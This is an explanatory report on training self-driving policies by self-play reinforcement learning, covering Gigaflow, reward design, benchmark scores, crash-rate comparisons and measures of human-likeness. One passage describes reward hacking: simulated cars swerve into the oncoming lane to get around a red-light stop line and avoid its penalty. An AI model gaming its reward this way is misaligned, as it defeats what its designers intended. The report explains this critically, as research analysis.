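# Human-like driving learned without human examples, and what it means for road safety

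## What does it mean to learn to drive without seeing people drive?

Self-play reinforcement learning is a method for training the decision-making part of a self-driving car in simulation. One program controls every car in a simulated town, gains points when a car arrives and loses points when it crashes, and adjusts itself until arrivals are common and crashes rare. In its pure form, the method uses no examples of human driving. It had produced superhuman players of Go and chess before several research groups applied it to traffic. Some of the resulting simulated road users, called agents, merge, queue and give way much as people do, while others speed and squeeze past.

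When two cars meet on a street where parked vans leave room for only one, human drivers settle who goes first in a second or two, with a touch of the brakes or a flash of the headlights. They draw on years of similar meetings. An agent that has never watched a person drive has no such experience, and what it does depends on its training. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) shows a purely self-trained policy steering its car through a narrow gap in traffic, while a second policy, whose training included a little human driving, waits for the others to pass. In tests reported in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), a car pulled out to pass a vehicle while another car was coming towards it. The two facing cars braked in time, but then neither did anything to end the standoff.

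### One car, a tenth of a second at a time

In the simulator of Cornelisse and colleagues, time advances in steps of a tenth of a second. At each step, a car's *policy*, a neural network with about 650,000 adjustable numbers, takes in a description of the surroundings and picks a small movement by choosing how far to go forward, how far to go sideways and how much to turn. This amounts to choosing steering and acceleration, because the simulator limits how much the speed can change between steps. If the car is moving at 8 metres per second (about 29 km/h), braking at the simulator's limit slows it to 7.2 metres per second after one step, 6.4 after two and 5.6 after three.

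After every step the simulator also returns a number called the *reward*, which is +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 the rest of the time. The three braking steps therefore earn 0, and whether they were good choices becomes clear only seconds later, when the car gets through or crashes. *Reinforcement learning* is the family of methods for tracing such delayed results back to the choices that led to them.

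The usual algorithm in this field, proximal policy optimisation, uses a second network, called the critic, to estimate how much reward a car in a given situation will go on to collect. If the car brakes and then collects more than the estimate, the algorithm makes braking a little more likely in similar situations, and if it collects less, a little less likely. At the start, the car's choices are close to random. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Eugene Vinitsky on self-play for self-driving*, Vinitsky, a New York University professor who worked on Apple's driving simulator Gigaflow, recalled that during the first ten hours of simulation, cars were scattered across the road, smashing into each other and driving off it.

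The policy's aim is to maximise the total reward over time, with later reward counting for less than earlier reward:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. This is called *discounting*. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Gigaflow, sets $\gamma$ to 0.999 for steps of 0.3 seconds. An arrival worth 1 point then counts for 0.980 if it comes after six seconds, and about 0.948 if the car first waits ten seconds at the gap. Waiting reduces the reward by only about 3 percent, but an agent will hurry if nothing else in its reward offsets that loss. People mostly don't drive like that. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that a human driver wants to arrive on time, not as soon as possible.

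*Imitation learning* works without a reward. Engineers take recordings of people driving, pair each situation with what the driver did next, and train the network to give that action a high probability. The resulting policy brakes at the narrow gap if the recorded drivers braked at similar gaps. According to *Argus* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026), most driving systems that run on cameras learn this way, and the method has two drawbacks. The policy has no example to follow in situations the recordings don't cover, and its errors compound. A car that drifts slightly off the line a person would have taken is then in a situation slightly unlike any recorded one, so it responds a bit worse and drifts further.

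Imitation also needs a lot of data. Cornelisse and colleagues trained plain imitation policies on different amounts of human driving and had each one steer a single car through recorded traffic. The car reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in 37 percent of scenes after training on 30 minutes of examples, and in 67 percent after training on 30 hours. A reinforcement learner instead generates its own experience, including mistakes, for as long as there is money for computing.

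### Who drives the other cars?

Researchers must decide how the traffic around a simulated car behaves. One option is *human replay*, in which the surrounding vehicles repeat movements recorded from real people. These vehicles do not react to the tested car, so if it stops where the recorded driver kept going, the vehicle behind may hit it. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore count at-fault collisions, which a scoring rule attributes to the tested car, separately from contact of any kind.

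Another option is a formula. The *Intelligent Driver Model*, or IDM, sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead:

$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\big[\,1 - (v/v_0)^4 - (s^*/s)^2\,\big]$$

In this equation $a$ is the car's maximum acceleration, $v$ its speed, $v_0$ its desired speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $s^*$ the desired gap. The exponent 4 on the speed term is the usual choice. On an empty road at half its desired speed, the car accelerates at about 94 percent of $a$. If a vehicle then appears at half the desired gap, the last term rises to 4 and the car brakes at roughly three times $a$. IDM cars therefore react only to what is in front of them on their own path, and the equation has no term for two drivers working out who goes first.

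*Self-play* fills the road with copies of the policy being trained. Vinitsky deliberately defined it loosely for Interconnects, as anything in which an agent plays a copy of itself, because experts disagree about exactly what counts. Each copy acts on its own view of the scene. As the policy improves, the surrounding traffic improves too, and training gets harder without anyone designing a curriculum.

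Learning without human examples works in Go and chess because the program is scored on winning, which is the entire aim of the game, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Vinitsky notes that a best way to play exists in principle, though nobody has found it for Go, and that nobody could beat a player who used it. As a program gets closer to playing that way, it gets better against every opponent, including humans it has never played.

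Driving has no equivalent of winning. Each driver has a destination that the others have to guess. When two drivers meet at a gap, both would like to go first and neither wants a crash, so their interests partly conflict and partly overlap. Cornelisse and colleagues call this a mixed-motive game. They warn that an agent rewarded only for arriving safely may well learn to arrive in reverse, sideways, or on the wrong side of the road. Copies of an agent can also settle on habits that work well among themselves but that no outsider shares. Vinitsky's example is a private blinker code in which left, left, right, right, left, left means a left turn at 25 miles per hour.

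### Lists in place of cameras

The "description of the surroundings" that a policy takes in is usually a list of numbers. For Cornelisse and colleagues, the list has 1,124 numbers covering the car's own state; the position, size, heading and speed of up to 31 other road users within 50 metres; and up to 128 short pieces of nearby road. A real car would need a perception system to produce such a list from cameras, radar or laser scanners, but the simulator supplies it free of error.

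Learning to drive through self-play requires a fast simulator. Each of the self-play policies trained on 20 billion steps, in a simulator that runs about 390,000 steps per second on one graphics card. Yin (2026) argues in *Pictura* that this step rate determines what the agent can observe, because simulators that render realistic images run far fewer parallel worlds than self-play requires.

This omission is large because a policy that reads the simulator's internal state can learn to rely on exact speeds and on vehicles hidden behind other vehicles. Yin and colleagues note that no camera could recover either. Sisask and colleagues, who hope to put their policy on a real car in Tartu, Estonia, consider the assumption of perfect observation one of the more fundamental limits of their work.

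Policies trained by self-play have begun to drive from camera views. *Pictura* trains by self-play on crude views drawn in flat colours, which take little computing power to render. *Argus* starts with a policy trained on similar drawings for 5 million hours of simulated driving, mostly self-play with some recorded traffic mixed in near the end. It then gives the policy a new image-reading part, which needed only about 25 hours of realistic camera views to train while the driving part stayed frozen. *Argus* was tested only in simulators, some of them reconstructed from real scenes.

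### Where people get in anyway

An agent that has never observed human drivers still gets a lot of human help, starting with the map. People built the roads and marked the lanes. On the map that Sisask and colleagues use, 436 km of Tartu's lanes form a network in which one lane leads to another only if a vehicle may legally drive from the first to the second. The program plans every route on this network, so the agent's waypoints lie along a legal path before it makes any choices. Vinitsky told Interconnects that the method works partly because institutions, laws and norms leave human drivers with less freedom than one might think.

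Designers also use the reward to teach traffic law. They subtract points for crossing a red light and add small amounts for staying in the lane and facing the right way. Vinitsky considers some of this unavoidable because a stop sign is a human concept, and copies practicing with one another would never learn what it means.

The third source is the scenes themselves, which Cornelisse and colleagues take from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic from the robotaxi company Waymo. Each car starts where a real road user started, and its destination is where that road user was at the end of the nine-second recording. The car isn't given the path in between, but the two end points reveal which turn the person took and roughly how far they travelled in that time. This is also true of their baseline "without human data". They also set the limits on how far a car can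 move or turn in one step after examining about 11 million recorded movements.

| Study | Road map | Traffic rules in the reward | Starts and destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | Altered versions of eight synthetic maps | Red lights, lane direction, lane keeping | Random |
| Sisask and colleagues | Real map of Tartu | Red lights, lane direction, lane keeping | Random starts, routes along legal lanes |
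| Cornelisse and colleagues | Road layouts from Waymo recordings | None beyond staying on the road | From recordings |

"No human data" describes rather different experiments. The study with the simplest reward uses the most recorded data, while the two that use no recordings include more traffic law in the reward. *SHRED* (2026) explicitly distinguishes between earlier work that started from logged Waymo positions and its own fully generated scenes. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), the phrase means only that the policy adapts to a new city by self-play on that city's map, without demonstrations from that city.

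### Resembling people and getting along with them

In this report, driving is *human-like* if it resembles the way people drive, either by a statistical measure or in an observer's judgement. It is *human-compatible* if people can share the road with it safely, whether or not it resembles human driving. Cornelisse and colleagues closely link the two, writing that a human-compatible agent should "blend in" with human drivers. This is reasonable, because other drivers can anticipate a car that behaves like the rest. *SPACeR* (2025) raises the related concern that policies built to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people.

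Human-like drivers can be hard to share the road with. Reading messages at the wheel is human-like, while a car that always kept twice the usual distance would be easy to drive near even though hardly anyone drives that way. In tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, the imitation model whose motion best matched the human recordings caused more collisions than a self-play policy that matched them less closely.

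One form of incompatible driving is *abusive* driving, which gets ahead by forcing others to brake, swerve or wait. For example, a driver might pull out of a side street knowing that the car on the main road will have to brake. At the narrow gap, an abusive driver keeps going. With a reward of +1 for arriving and −1 for crashing, that driver loses nothing as long as the other car stops, because there is no penalty for making someone else brake.

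*Pathological* driving scores well on the reward while defeating its purpose, much as a motorist might cut across a petrol station forecourt to avoid a red light. Sisask and colleagues found nearly the same behaviour in their agents. Their simulator deducted points when a car crossed a red stop line, but the line spanned only the lane leading into the junction. Some cars swung into the oncoming lane to get around the line and ran the light without the penalty.

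## How did agents learn to drive only from one another?

Sisask and colleagues, whose cars swung around the red stop line, modelled much of their simulator on Gigaflow. Vinitsky told Interconnects that about eight researchers and engineers at Apple spent a year and a half building it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues published the results in February 2025 and presented them at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. They trained a single policy by having it drive among copies of itself for 1.6 billion km in simulation. They then tested it in three benchmark simulators where it had never trained, and it beat the previous best score in each.

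### Eight towns and no script

The agents train on eight road maps from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with invented towns. Each map has between 4 and 40 km of lanes, and together they have 136 km. Gigaflow stretches, skews and mirrors the maps into 128 variants, which makes it harder for a network to memorise particular junctions.

Each simulated world starts with 1 to 150 agents at random places on the road. Every agent gets a destination, with up to three waypoints on the way, and has up to six minutes to drive. Nobody writes scenarios. Traffic jams and standoffs arise because the agents' routes cross. As training goes on, the agents begin to take turns at merges, work through crowded roundabouts and turn around when an accident blocks the way.

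Every 0.3 seconds, an agent receives a new list of numbers describing its own motion and size, the nearby road edges, stop lines and traffic lights, and the position, heading, speed and size of the 20 nearest road users. The list also includes points along the surrounding lanes, each with its driving distance to the agent's destination, which provide roughly the guidance a satnav would. It doesn't include the other road users' destinations or rewards.

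The policy responds with one of 12 actions, each combining a forward and a sideways *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. Suppose a car with average controls is cruising at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and the policy picks the hardest braking action, −15 metres per second cubed, twice in a row. After the first step, the car is braking at 4.5 metres per second squared and has slowed to 14.3 metres per second. After the second, it is braking at the simulator's limit of 5 metres per second squared and has slowed to 12.9 metres per second. Because braking takes a moment to build up, the policy has to start braking early.

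One policy controls every kind of road user. Its inputs include the agent's length (0.8 to 7 metres) and width (0.8 to 3 metres), and the smallest agents take up about as much room as a pedestrian. When the researchers changed only the vehicle's size, a narrow one squeezed past an obstacle, a compact one made a U-turn and a larger one needed a three-point turn. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, a later self-play system from the company Applied Intuition, object that all these road users obey the same equations of motion, so a truck differs from a car only in size. They also note that Gigaflow's training world has no construction zones or jaywalkers.

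Agents receive rewards for reaching waypoints and destinations, and penalties for crashing, leaving the road and committing traffic offences. The relative weights of these rewards and penalties vary from agent to agent.

### Learning from the surprising fifth

Gigaflow's policy and critic networks are small, with about 3 million parameters (adjustable numbers) each. The usually quoted figure of six million counts both, but only the policy is needed to drive. The policy has no memory of earlier steps and does not search through possible futures.

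A small encoder turns each nearby vehicle or piece of road into a separate list of numbers, and the policy keeps only the largest number at each position across these lists. The policy can therefore take in the vehicles and pieces of road in any order, and their number can grow. The researchers trained the policy with 20 neighbours in view and later ran it with 40.

Training uses proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm from the previous section, with one important change. Most driving is uneventful, and the critic soon predicts it almost perfectly. For a single step, the gap between the critic's estimate and the outcome is

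$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the critic's estimate for situation $s_t$. Take a car on an empty straight road, with an estimate of 0.80 before and after the step and no reward in between. With $\gamma$ at 0.999, the gap is −0.0008, and there is next to nothing to learn. If a van pulls out and the estimate drops to 0.50, the gap is about −0.30.

Gigaflow adds up such gaps over the following steps, with less weight on later ones, to get an estimate $\hat{A}_t$ called the *advantage*. It then discards every step for which

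$$|\hat{A}_t| < 0.01\,\bar{A}_{\max}$$

where $\bar{A}_{\max}$ is a running average of the largest advantages seen in training. If that average stands at 3, the threshold is 0.03. An advantage as small as the gap on the empty road falls below it, while one as large as the gap caused by the van stays in.

The filter removes about 80 percent of all steps, and over 90 percent early in training. It raised training speed from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps per second. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues expected the speedup but were surprised that the filter also produced a better policy. In a shorter comparison, agents trained without the filter levelled off at a substantially lower performance on one CARLA test and failed to reach up to 5 percent of their goals in time.

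Eight graphics cards run 38,400 worlds at once, with room for 5.76 million agents in total. A full run takes under ten days and covers more than a trillion *transitions* (one transition is one step by one agent). That amounts to about 9,500 years of driving at an average of 19 km/h. The researchers estimate the cost at under $5 per million kilometres, so a full run costs about $8,000 in rented computing.

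Vinitsky told Interconnects that the agents need so much experience because reinforcement learning explores very inefficiently. He thinks a policy could learn much faster if a perfect model of human driving controlled all the other cars. No such model exists, and self-play works without one but requires a trillion samples.

### From pile-ups to merging

In the chaotic early training that Vinitsky described, cars that collide stop where they are and block the road. The other cars gradually learn to steer around the wrecks, which also teaches them to pass obstacles in general. The distances in the paper fit this description. Over the first 10 billion transitions, the agents covered about 3 million km at an average of 3.6 km/h, which is slower than walking. Over the first 100 billion, they averaged about 11 km/h.

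To track how one skill developed, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues saved the policy at several points in training and tested each version 100 times on the same problem. In this problem, an obstruction closes all but one lane of a highway, and the cars in the closed lanes have to merge. The training times below are converted at the run's average speed.

| Transitions so far | Approximate training time | What happens at the bottleneck |
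|---|---|---|
| 100 million | Under 2 minutes | Cars leave their lanes and crash |
| 1 billion | 14 minutes | Cars move forward and avoid collisions, but only those on the right get through |
| 5 billion | 70 minutes | Some cars merge, while those in the leftmost lane usually fail |
| 10 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes | Cars in the left lane sometimes merge, but not reliably |
| 100 billion | 23 hours | All cars get through without incident |

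The policy took far longer to master a harder test, in which road closures force three streams of traffic into one at a junction without traffic lights. Early versions managed only the right turn. Cars that had to turn left across traffic or make a U-turn succeeded later, and all cars got through reliably only after a trillion transitions. If training had stopped after a day, the policy would have merged well on a highway but still failed at this junction.

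The same policy controls every car in both tests, so each merge is between drivers with identical habits. The researchers also put the policy next to a scripted vehicle and changed only what that vehicle did. When the car in front stopped, the policy overtook it. When a neighbouring car cut in, the policy changed lanes to avoid it. A car that needed to turn around made a three-point turn if the oncoming vehicle stopped, and drove around the block if it didn't. These tests are better evidence that the policy reacts to other drivers, although a scripted car follows its path whatever the policy does.

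The policy also takes account of things that are far away. In one test, it chose a different route because of an obstruction 156 metres down the road. Gigaflow discounts future rewards mildly enough to make such detours worth learning, since a reward one minute away still counts for 82 percent of its value.

Vinitsky thinks the copies didn't settle on something like the private blinker code because few ways of driving work for agents that don't know where anyone is going and are heavily penalized for crashing. In his view, that pressure, a little reward design and a very large amount of training are enough to produce broadly sensible driving.

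### Driving in simulators it had never seen

The three benchmarks test whether the policy works outside its training environment. The CARLA routes are 1 to 3 km long and contain staged emergencies, such as a pedestrian who darts into the road. The *driving score* is the percentage of the route completed, scaled down for each offence. The other two benchmarks, nuPlan and Waymax, use scenes from recordings of real streets, in which the tested car drives for 8 to 14 seconds and covers less than 100 metres. The policy ran *zero-shot* in all three, meaning that the researchers did not train it further for the tests.

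| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier result in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 94 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, Val14 scenes | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.16 | 94.3 at most |

The earlier CARLA results come from hand-written programs that, like Gigaflow, had exact information about the surrounding traffic. Waymax has no overall score, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made one. It is the percentage of scenes in which the policy neither collides nor leaves the road, reduced if the policy covers less distance than the recorded drivers did. They gave the earlier systems full marks for distance, which if anything favours those systems.

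The benchmarks score driving differently. CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting a car, while nuPlan doesn't penalize it but lowers the score for slow progress and hard braking. One policy did well under both sets of rules, on maps from several real cities, which is strong evidence that it had learned more than the quirks of eight invented towns.

The results are weaker evidence about driving among people. The paper's introduction describes the real-world tests as taking place "amidst recorded human drivers", but versions of the Intelligent Driver Model control the other cars in both nuPlan and Waymax. In nuPlan these cars follow the middle of the lane. In Waymax they follow the paths that people took, but the model sets their speeds. The tests therefore combine real streets, starting positions and sensor errors with simulated reactions from other drivers.

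Wu and colleagues report that replaying the human driver's path scores 82.05 on the nuPlan test, compared with 93.8 for Gigaflow. In Waymax, the replayed human drives end in a collision in 0.61 percent of scenes, compared with 0.43 percent for Gigaflow. The people in the recordings were responding to traffic that has since been replaced by formula-driven traffic, and a replay can't adjust to the change. A higher score than the replay therefore doesn't prove that a system drives better than a person.

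### Who caused the remaining crashes?

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision in the two benchmarks built on recordings and released videos of them. In nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes and, by their count, caused none of them. They attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor errors, such as a road user appearing inside the tested car. In four, a pedestrian following a recorded path ran into the car while it was standing still or taking evasive action. In the last two, another vehicle had run a red light.

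Waymax produced 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers attribute 104 of them to the formula-driven cars, some of which swerved into the tested vehicle. Another 78 scenes began with a collision already under way, usually with a pedestrian. The researchers judged the remaining five, about one in 8,800 scenes, to be avoidable and the policy's fault, though they mention contributing factors. In one example, the policy was trying to escape a car approaching fast from behind.

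The researchers are not neutral judges of Gigaflow's crashes, because they built it. They found it at fault in none of them, but its score for avoiding at-fault collisions under nuPlan's automatic scoring was 98.4 out of 100, which means some were counted against it. The researchers' explanations are still plausible, since no driver can avoid a crash that has happened before the scene begins. The CARLA analysis is less complete, as it gives no cause for 31 percent of the offences. It attributes 33 percent to gridlock among CARLA's own cars, 20 percent to pedestrians and cyclists who dart into the road, and 16 percent to unreliable checks at stop signs and red lights.

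*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) later reached 90.6 on the same nuPlan test with 500 million training samples, one two-thousandth of Gigaflow's total. But its policy had trained in the nuPlan simulator, whereas Gigaflow's had never run there before the test. *CaRL* also converted the Longest6 routes to a newer version of CARLA, in which other cars go up to 80 km/h, two to three times as fast as before. Its policy scored 64 on these harder routes, which can't be compared with Gigaflow's 92 on the old ones.

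Groups outside Apple have had mixed success with the same approach. A policy from Wu and colleagues scored 94.19 on the nuPlan test, slightly above Gigaflow. It also learned without human demonstrations, but it practised among cars controlled by formulas as well as copies of itself. Sisask and colleagues scored between 17 and 30 on the three sets of CARLA routes, using smaller networks, a different map and far less simulated driving.

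### What does one incident in 3 million kilometres mean?

In the paper's long test, run in Gigaflow's own simulator, cars drove an average of 3 million km, or 17.5 years of nonstop driving, for each time one hit something or left the road. The test consisted of ten-minute drives, and 17.5 years is the combined length of about 920,000 of them.

For this test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made the training world much calmer. They put 50 cars in each world, gave them all the same cautious reward settings, and removed the random disturbances in how vehicles respond to their controls. They also replaced the randomised traffic lights with ordinary coordinated ones. The policy acted 15 times a second, up from about three in training, and its measurements made vehicles appear 10 cm larger on each side to leave a margin for error. Vehicles were at least 2 metres long and 1.5 metres wide, so there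 were no pedestrians or bicycles.

Reaching such a low crash rate also took a lot of debugging. Once the policy rarely made mistakes, most of the remaining crashes came from rare software faults. The team watched videos of the incidents and fixed the causes one by one. Most of the remaining departures from the road were cars crossing thin gaps in the map's surface, some less than a millimetre wide, that don't exist on real streets.

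The paper cites two crash rates for human drivers: one police-reported crash per 829,000 km in the United States as a whole, and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. Gigaflow's distance is 3.6 times the national one and about 120 times the San Francisco one. Crash rates depend heavily on which crashes people count and where, as the gap between the two human figures shows. The San Francisco rate comes from Cruise's *human ridehail crash rate benchmark*, in which the robotaxi company and its university partners analysed 5.6 million miles of driving by people who carry passengers for ride-hailing services. UMTRI (2023), the University of Michigan institute that worked on the study, notes that these people drove on dense, low-speed city streets, and that police-reported crashes include only those that cause more damage or injury.

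Gigaflow's count is stricter than a police report because it includes even the lightest touch between two vehicles. In nearly every other respect, the comparison favours the simulation. On real roads, drunk, tired and distracted drivers sometimes hit careful ones, whereas every car in the Gigaflow test was driven by the same careful policy. The 3 million km are good evidence that cautious copies of this policy can share a road with one another for a very long time. But the test included no people, so it can't show how often the policy would crash among them.

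Vinitsky summed up the project for Interconnects as human-level driving without human data, but warned beforehand that this was the extreme version and that he would walk it back. The driving took place in simulation, where he said the ability to measure human-level driving "is limited in a lot of ways". He thought such a policy might do reasonably well on a real road after a few days of training, and he would like to test that with a safety driver in the car.

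## How closely does the driving resemble that of people?

A low crash rate doesn't show that a policy drives like a person. A simulated car can get its collision rate to zero by never moving, as Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*. These Waymo researchers wanted simulated road users realistic enough to test a self-driving car against, so they set up a public contest that scored each entry on how closely its simulated motion matched the statistics of recorded traffic.

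Several groups that train drivers by self-play have since used this *realism score* to judge how human-like their agents are. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* prefers it to nuPlan's scoring, which mostly checks whether a car stays within set safety limits.

### Thirty-two versions of the same eight seconds

Each test scene is a 9.1-second recording from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The simulator receives the map and the first 1.1 seconds, then simulates the remaining 8 seconds for up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. It does this 32 times because the same beginning can lead to different futures. For example, a driver waiting to turn left may take the next gap or let it pass. The recording contains only one of these futures, so the score measures how probable that future is, judging by the 32 simulated ones.

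Nobody can easily compute the probability of a whole traffic scene, so the contest breaks it down into nine statistics:

- **Motion:** speed, acceleration, turning rate and change in turning rate.
- **Other road users:** distance to the nearest one, whether a collision happens, and *time to collision*, the number of seconds until impact if nobody changes speed.
- **The road:** distance to its edge, and whether the road user leaves it.

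For each statistic, the scoring program sorts the values from all 32 futures into the bins of a histogram. It then looks up $p(x_t)$, the share of simulated values that fall into the same bin as the recorded value $x_t$ at step $t$. Over the $T = 80$ steps of the scene, the result for one statistic is

$$m = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t)\right)$$

Suppose a recorded car drove at 10 metres per second for the first four seconds and at 12 for the last four. If 40 percent of the simulated speeds fall into the bin for 10 metres per second and 10 percent into the bin for 12, $m$ is the square root of 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.2. A simulator that copied the car exactly would put half its values in each bin and get 0.5. A simulator that drove at 12 metres per second first and then at 10 would also get 0.5, because the histogram ignores the order of the speeds.

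The realism score is a weighted average of the nine results. Collisions and road departures counted double in 2023. *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, an essay by Cornelisse, who led the study with 30 minutes of human data, gives their weight as 25 percent each, compared with 20 percent for the four motion statistics combined. The recordings themselves, entered 32 times over, scored only 0.722 that year, which Montali and colleagues treat as the practical maximum.

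These weights produce some odd results. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that a policy that kept every road user stationary scored 0.50. It did very badly on speed, but stationary road users seldom hit anything or leave the road. Gigaflow scored 0.62, a little over halfway between the stationary policy's score and that of the recordings.

### What did the different drivers score?

Two studies from 2026 compare self-play with other methods. Cornelisse and colleagues scored their policies alongside SMART, an imitation model that builds each road user's path from a learned stock of short movements. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) introduced BehaviorBench, a set of driving tests, in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* and used it to score several kinds of driver on the same scenes. Some of their self-play agents had a simple reward for arriving without crashing or leaving the road. Others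 used *reward conditioning*, in which each agent had its own random reward weights and the policy received them as input, so one network learned several driving styles.

*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) scored SUMO, a traffic simulator whose cars follow hand-written rules.

| Study | Driver | Realism score | Metric version and scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
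| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | Stationary road users | 0.50 | 2023, Waymo validation scenes |
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | Gigaflow | 0.62 | 2023, Waymo validation scenes |
| Montali and colleagues | Real recordings | 0.72 | 2023, Waymo test scenes |
| *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* | SUMO | 0.653 | 2024, Waymo test scenes |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | Self-play, bare reward | 0.680 | Version not specified, held-out Waymo scenes |
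| Cornelisse and colleagues | Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | 0.725 | Same |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | SMART | 0.755 | Same |
| Distelzweig and colleagues | Random driving | 0.41 | 2024, two sets of 1,000 Waymo scenes |
| Distelzweig and colleagues | Self-play, simple reward | 0.64 | Same |
| Distelzweig and colleagues | Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) | 0.67 | Same |
| Distelzweig and colleagues | Self-play, reward-conditioned | 0.68 to 0.70 | Same |
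| Distelzweig and colleagues | SMART | 0.74 | Same |
| Distelzweig and colleagues | Real recordings | 0.80 | Same |

Only scores from the same study are safe to compare. The winner of the 2023 contest reported a score of 0.517 in *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), but Montali and colleagues list the same entry at 0.645. The score rose because Waymo had corrected the way it computed collisions and road departures, according to the company's *Sim Agents (v0)*.

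The 2024 edition of Waymo's *Sim Agents* lists further changes, namely smoother estimates of speed, rounded vehicle shapes for collision checks and recalibrated histogram bins. The 2025 edition adds running red lights as a tenth statistic. Because of these changes, Gigaflow's score of 0.62 doesn't mean that it drives less like a person than the bare self-play policy, which scored 0.680.

Gigaflow's score also partly reflects things other than its driving policy. The policy drove the vehicles and bicycles, but a simple script moved the pedestrians. The researchers also added small random shifts to everyone's position to imitate sensor noise in the recordings, which raised the score by about 0.02 without improving the driving.

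### A formula that passes for a driver

The most awkward result for self-play comes from IDM, a formula that reacts only to the vehicle ahead. IDM scores 0.67, which is higher than the self-play agents with a simple reward and within 0.03 of the best reward-conditioned ones. Distelzweig and colleagues write that simple-reward self-play trails IDM on every axis, but the two tie on the road statistics. Self-play scores lower on motion (0.18 against 0.25 on the harder scenes) and on the statistics about other road users (0.72 against 0.76).

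Montali and colleagues describe IDM cars as overly accommodating, so a realism score near IDM's is weak evidence of human-like interaction. BehaviorBench adds to this doubt with two sets of scenes, one chosen at random and the other made up of merges, blocked lanes and crossing paths. Driving among other IDM cars, IDM scored 55 points out of 100 on the random scenes and 15 on the difficult ones, yet its realism score was 0.67 on both. Much of what the realism score measures is ordinary motion that a formula can handle, such as following a lane at a plausible speed.

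The score can also penalise good driving. In 5,000 randomly chosen Waymo scenes, Cornelisse found that 4.2 percent of the recorded paths included a collision and 16.3 percent left the road. Nearly all of these collisions must be labelling errors, since the data show normal driving. A policy that avoids one of these false collisions loses points for not matching the recording. Cornelisse scored a hypothetical driver that copied every recorded path, except that it never crashed or left the road. It got 0.72, which would have placed it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

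The contest's scoring also covers only some of the road users in a scene. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) therefore adds measures that compare the speeds and spacing of all moving road users with those in the recordings.

### The right route at the wrong speed

A simpler measure is the *average displacement error*, which is the distance between the simulated car and the recorded one at the same moment, averaged over the drive. Montali and colleagues left it out of the realism score because a driver often has several realistic options. If the recorded driver turned left and the simulated one turns right, the error soon grows to tens of metres, even if half of all drivers turn right there.

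Policies with the same realism score can have very different displacement errors. On the difficult scenes in BehaviorBench, the aggressive and cautious versions of the reward-conditioned policy both scored 0.68 for realism, but their displacement errors were 5.4 and 14.1 metres respectively. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute the aggressive version's smaller error to its higher target speed, which is closer to the average speed in the recordings.

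Displacement error is more informative when we know in which direction a car strays, so Cornelisse and colleagues split it into two parts. The *lateral* error is the distance from the car to the nearest point on the person's path. The *longitudinal* error is the distance along the path from that point to where the person was at that moment. Suppose a person has driven 40 metres down a straight street after five seconds. If the simulated car is then 55 metres down the street and 1 metre to the left of the person's path, its lateral error is 1 metre and its longitudinal error is 15 metres.

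| Policy | Longitudinal error | Lateral error | Average displacement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, bare reward | 13.33 m | 2.39 m | 14.07 m |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | 5.56 m | 1.27 m | 5.93 m |

The bare self-play policy stays fairly close to the human route but reaches each point on it too early. The longitudinal error doesn't distinguish early from late, but the bare policy reached its destination in 3.8 seconds on average, while the policy with human data took 6.4 and the recordings last nine. The videos also show the bare policy driving very fast. Much of its lateral error comes from swerving around the recorded cars.

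The small lateral error is less impressive than it looks, because the start and destination taken from each recording determine much of the path. They don't determine the timing, so speed is the better test of what the policy learned about human driving through self-play.

Gigaflow, whose reward has more parts, drives at a more human pace. In the Waymax test, it covered 7 percent more total distance than the recorded drivers. Its displacement error was 5.87 metres, compared with 2.26 for an imitation policy. In the realism test, it still differed most from people in speed, scoring 0.26 against 0.56 for the recordings. It came close on turning rate, with 0.51 against 0.56.

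### Can people tell the difference?

Statistics may not capture things that a person notices at once, such as a car hesitating at the wrong moment. Some researchers have therefore run versions of the Turing test, in which people judge whether a human or a machine is driving.

In *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models* (2024), participants judged videos of a car cutting into a lane. When a person was driving, 69 percent of participants identified the driver as human. The figure was 74 percent for a model that the researchers had optimised beforehand, 63 percent for one based on game theory and 35 percent for one that followed fixed rules. The researchers found no clear statistical difference between the human driver and either the optimised model or the game theory model.

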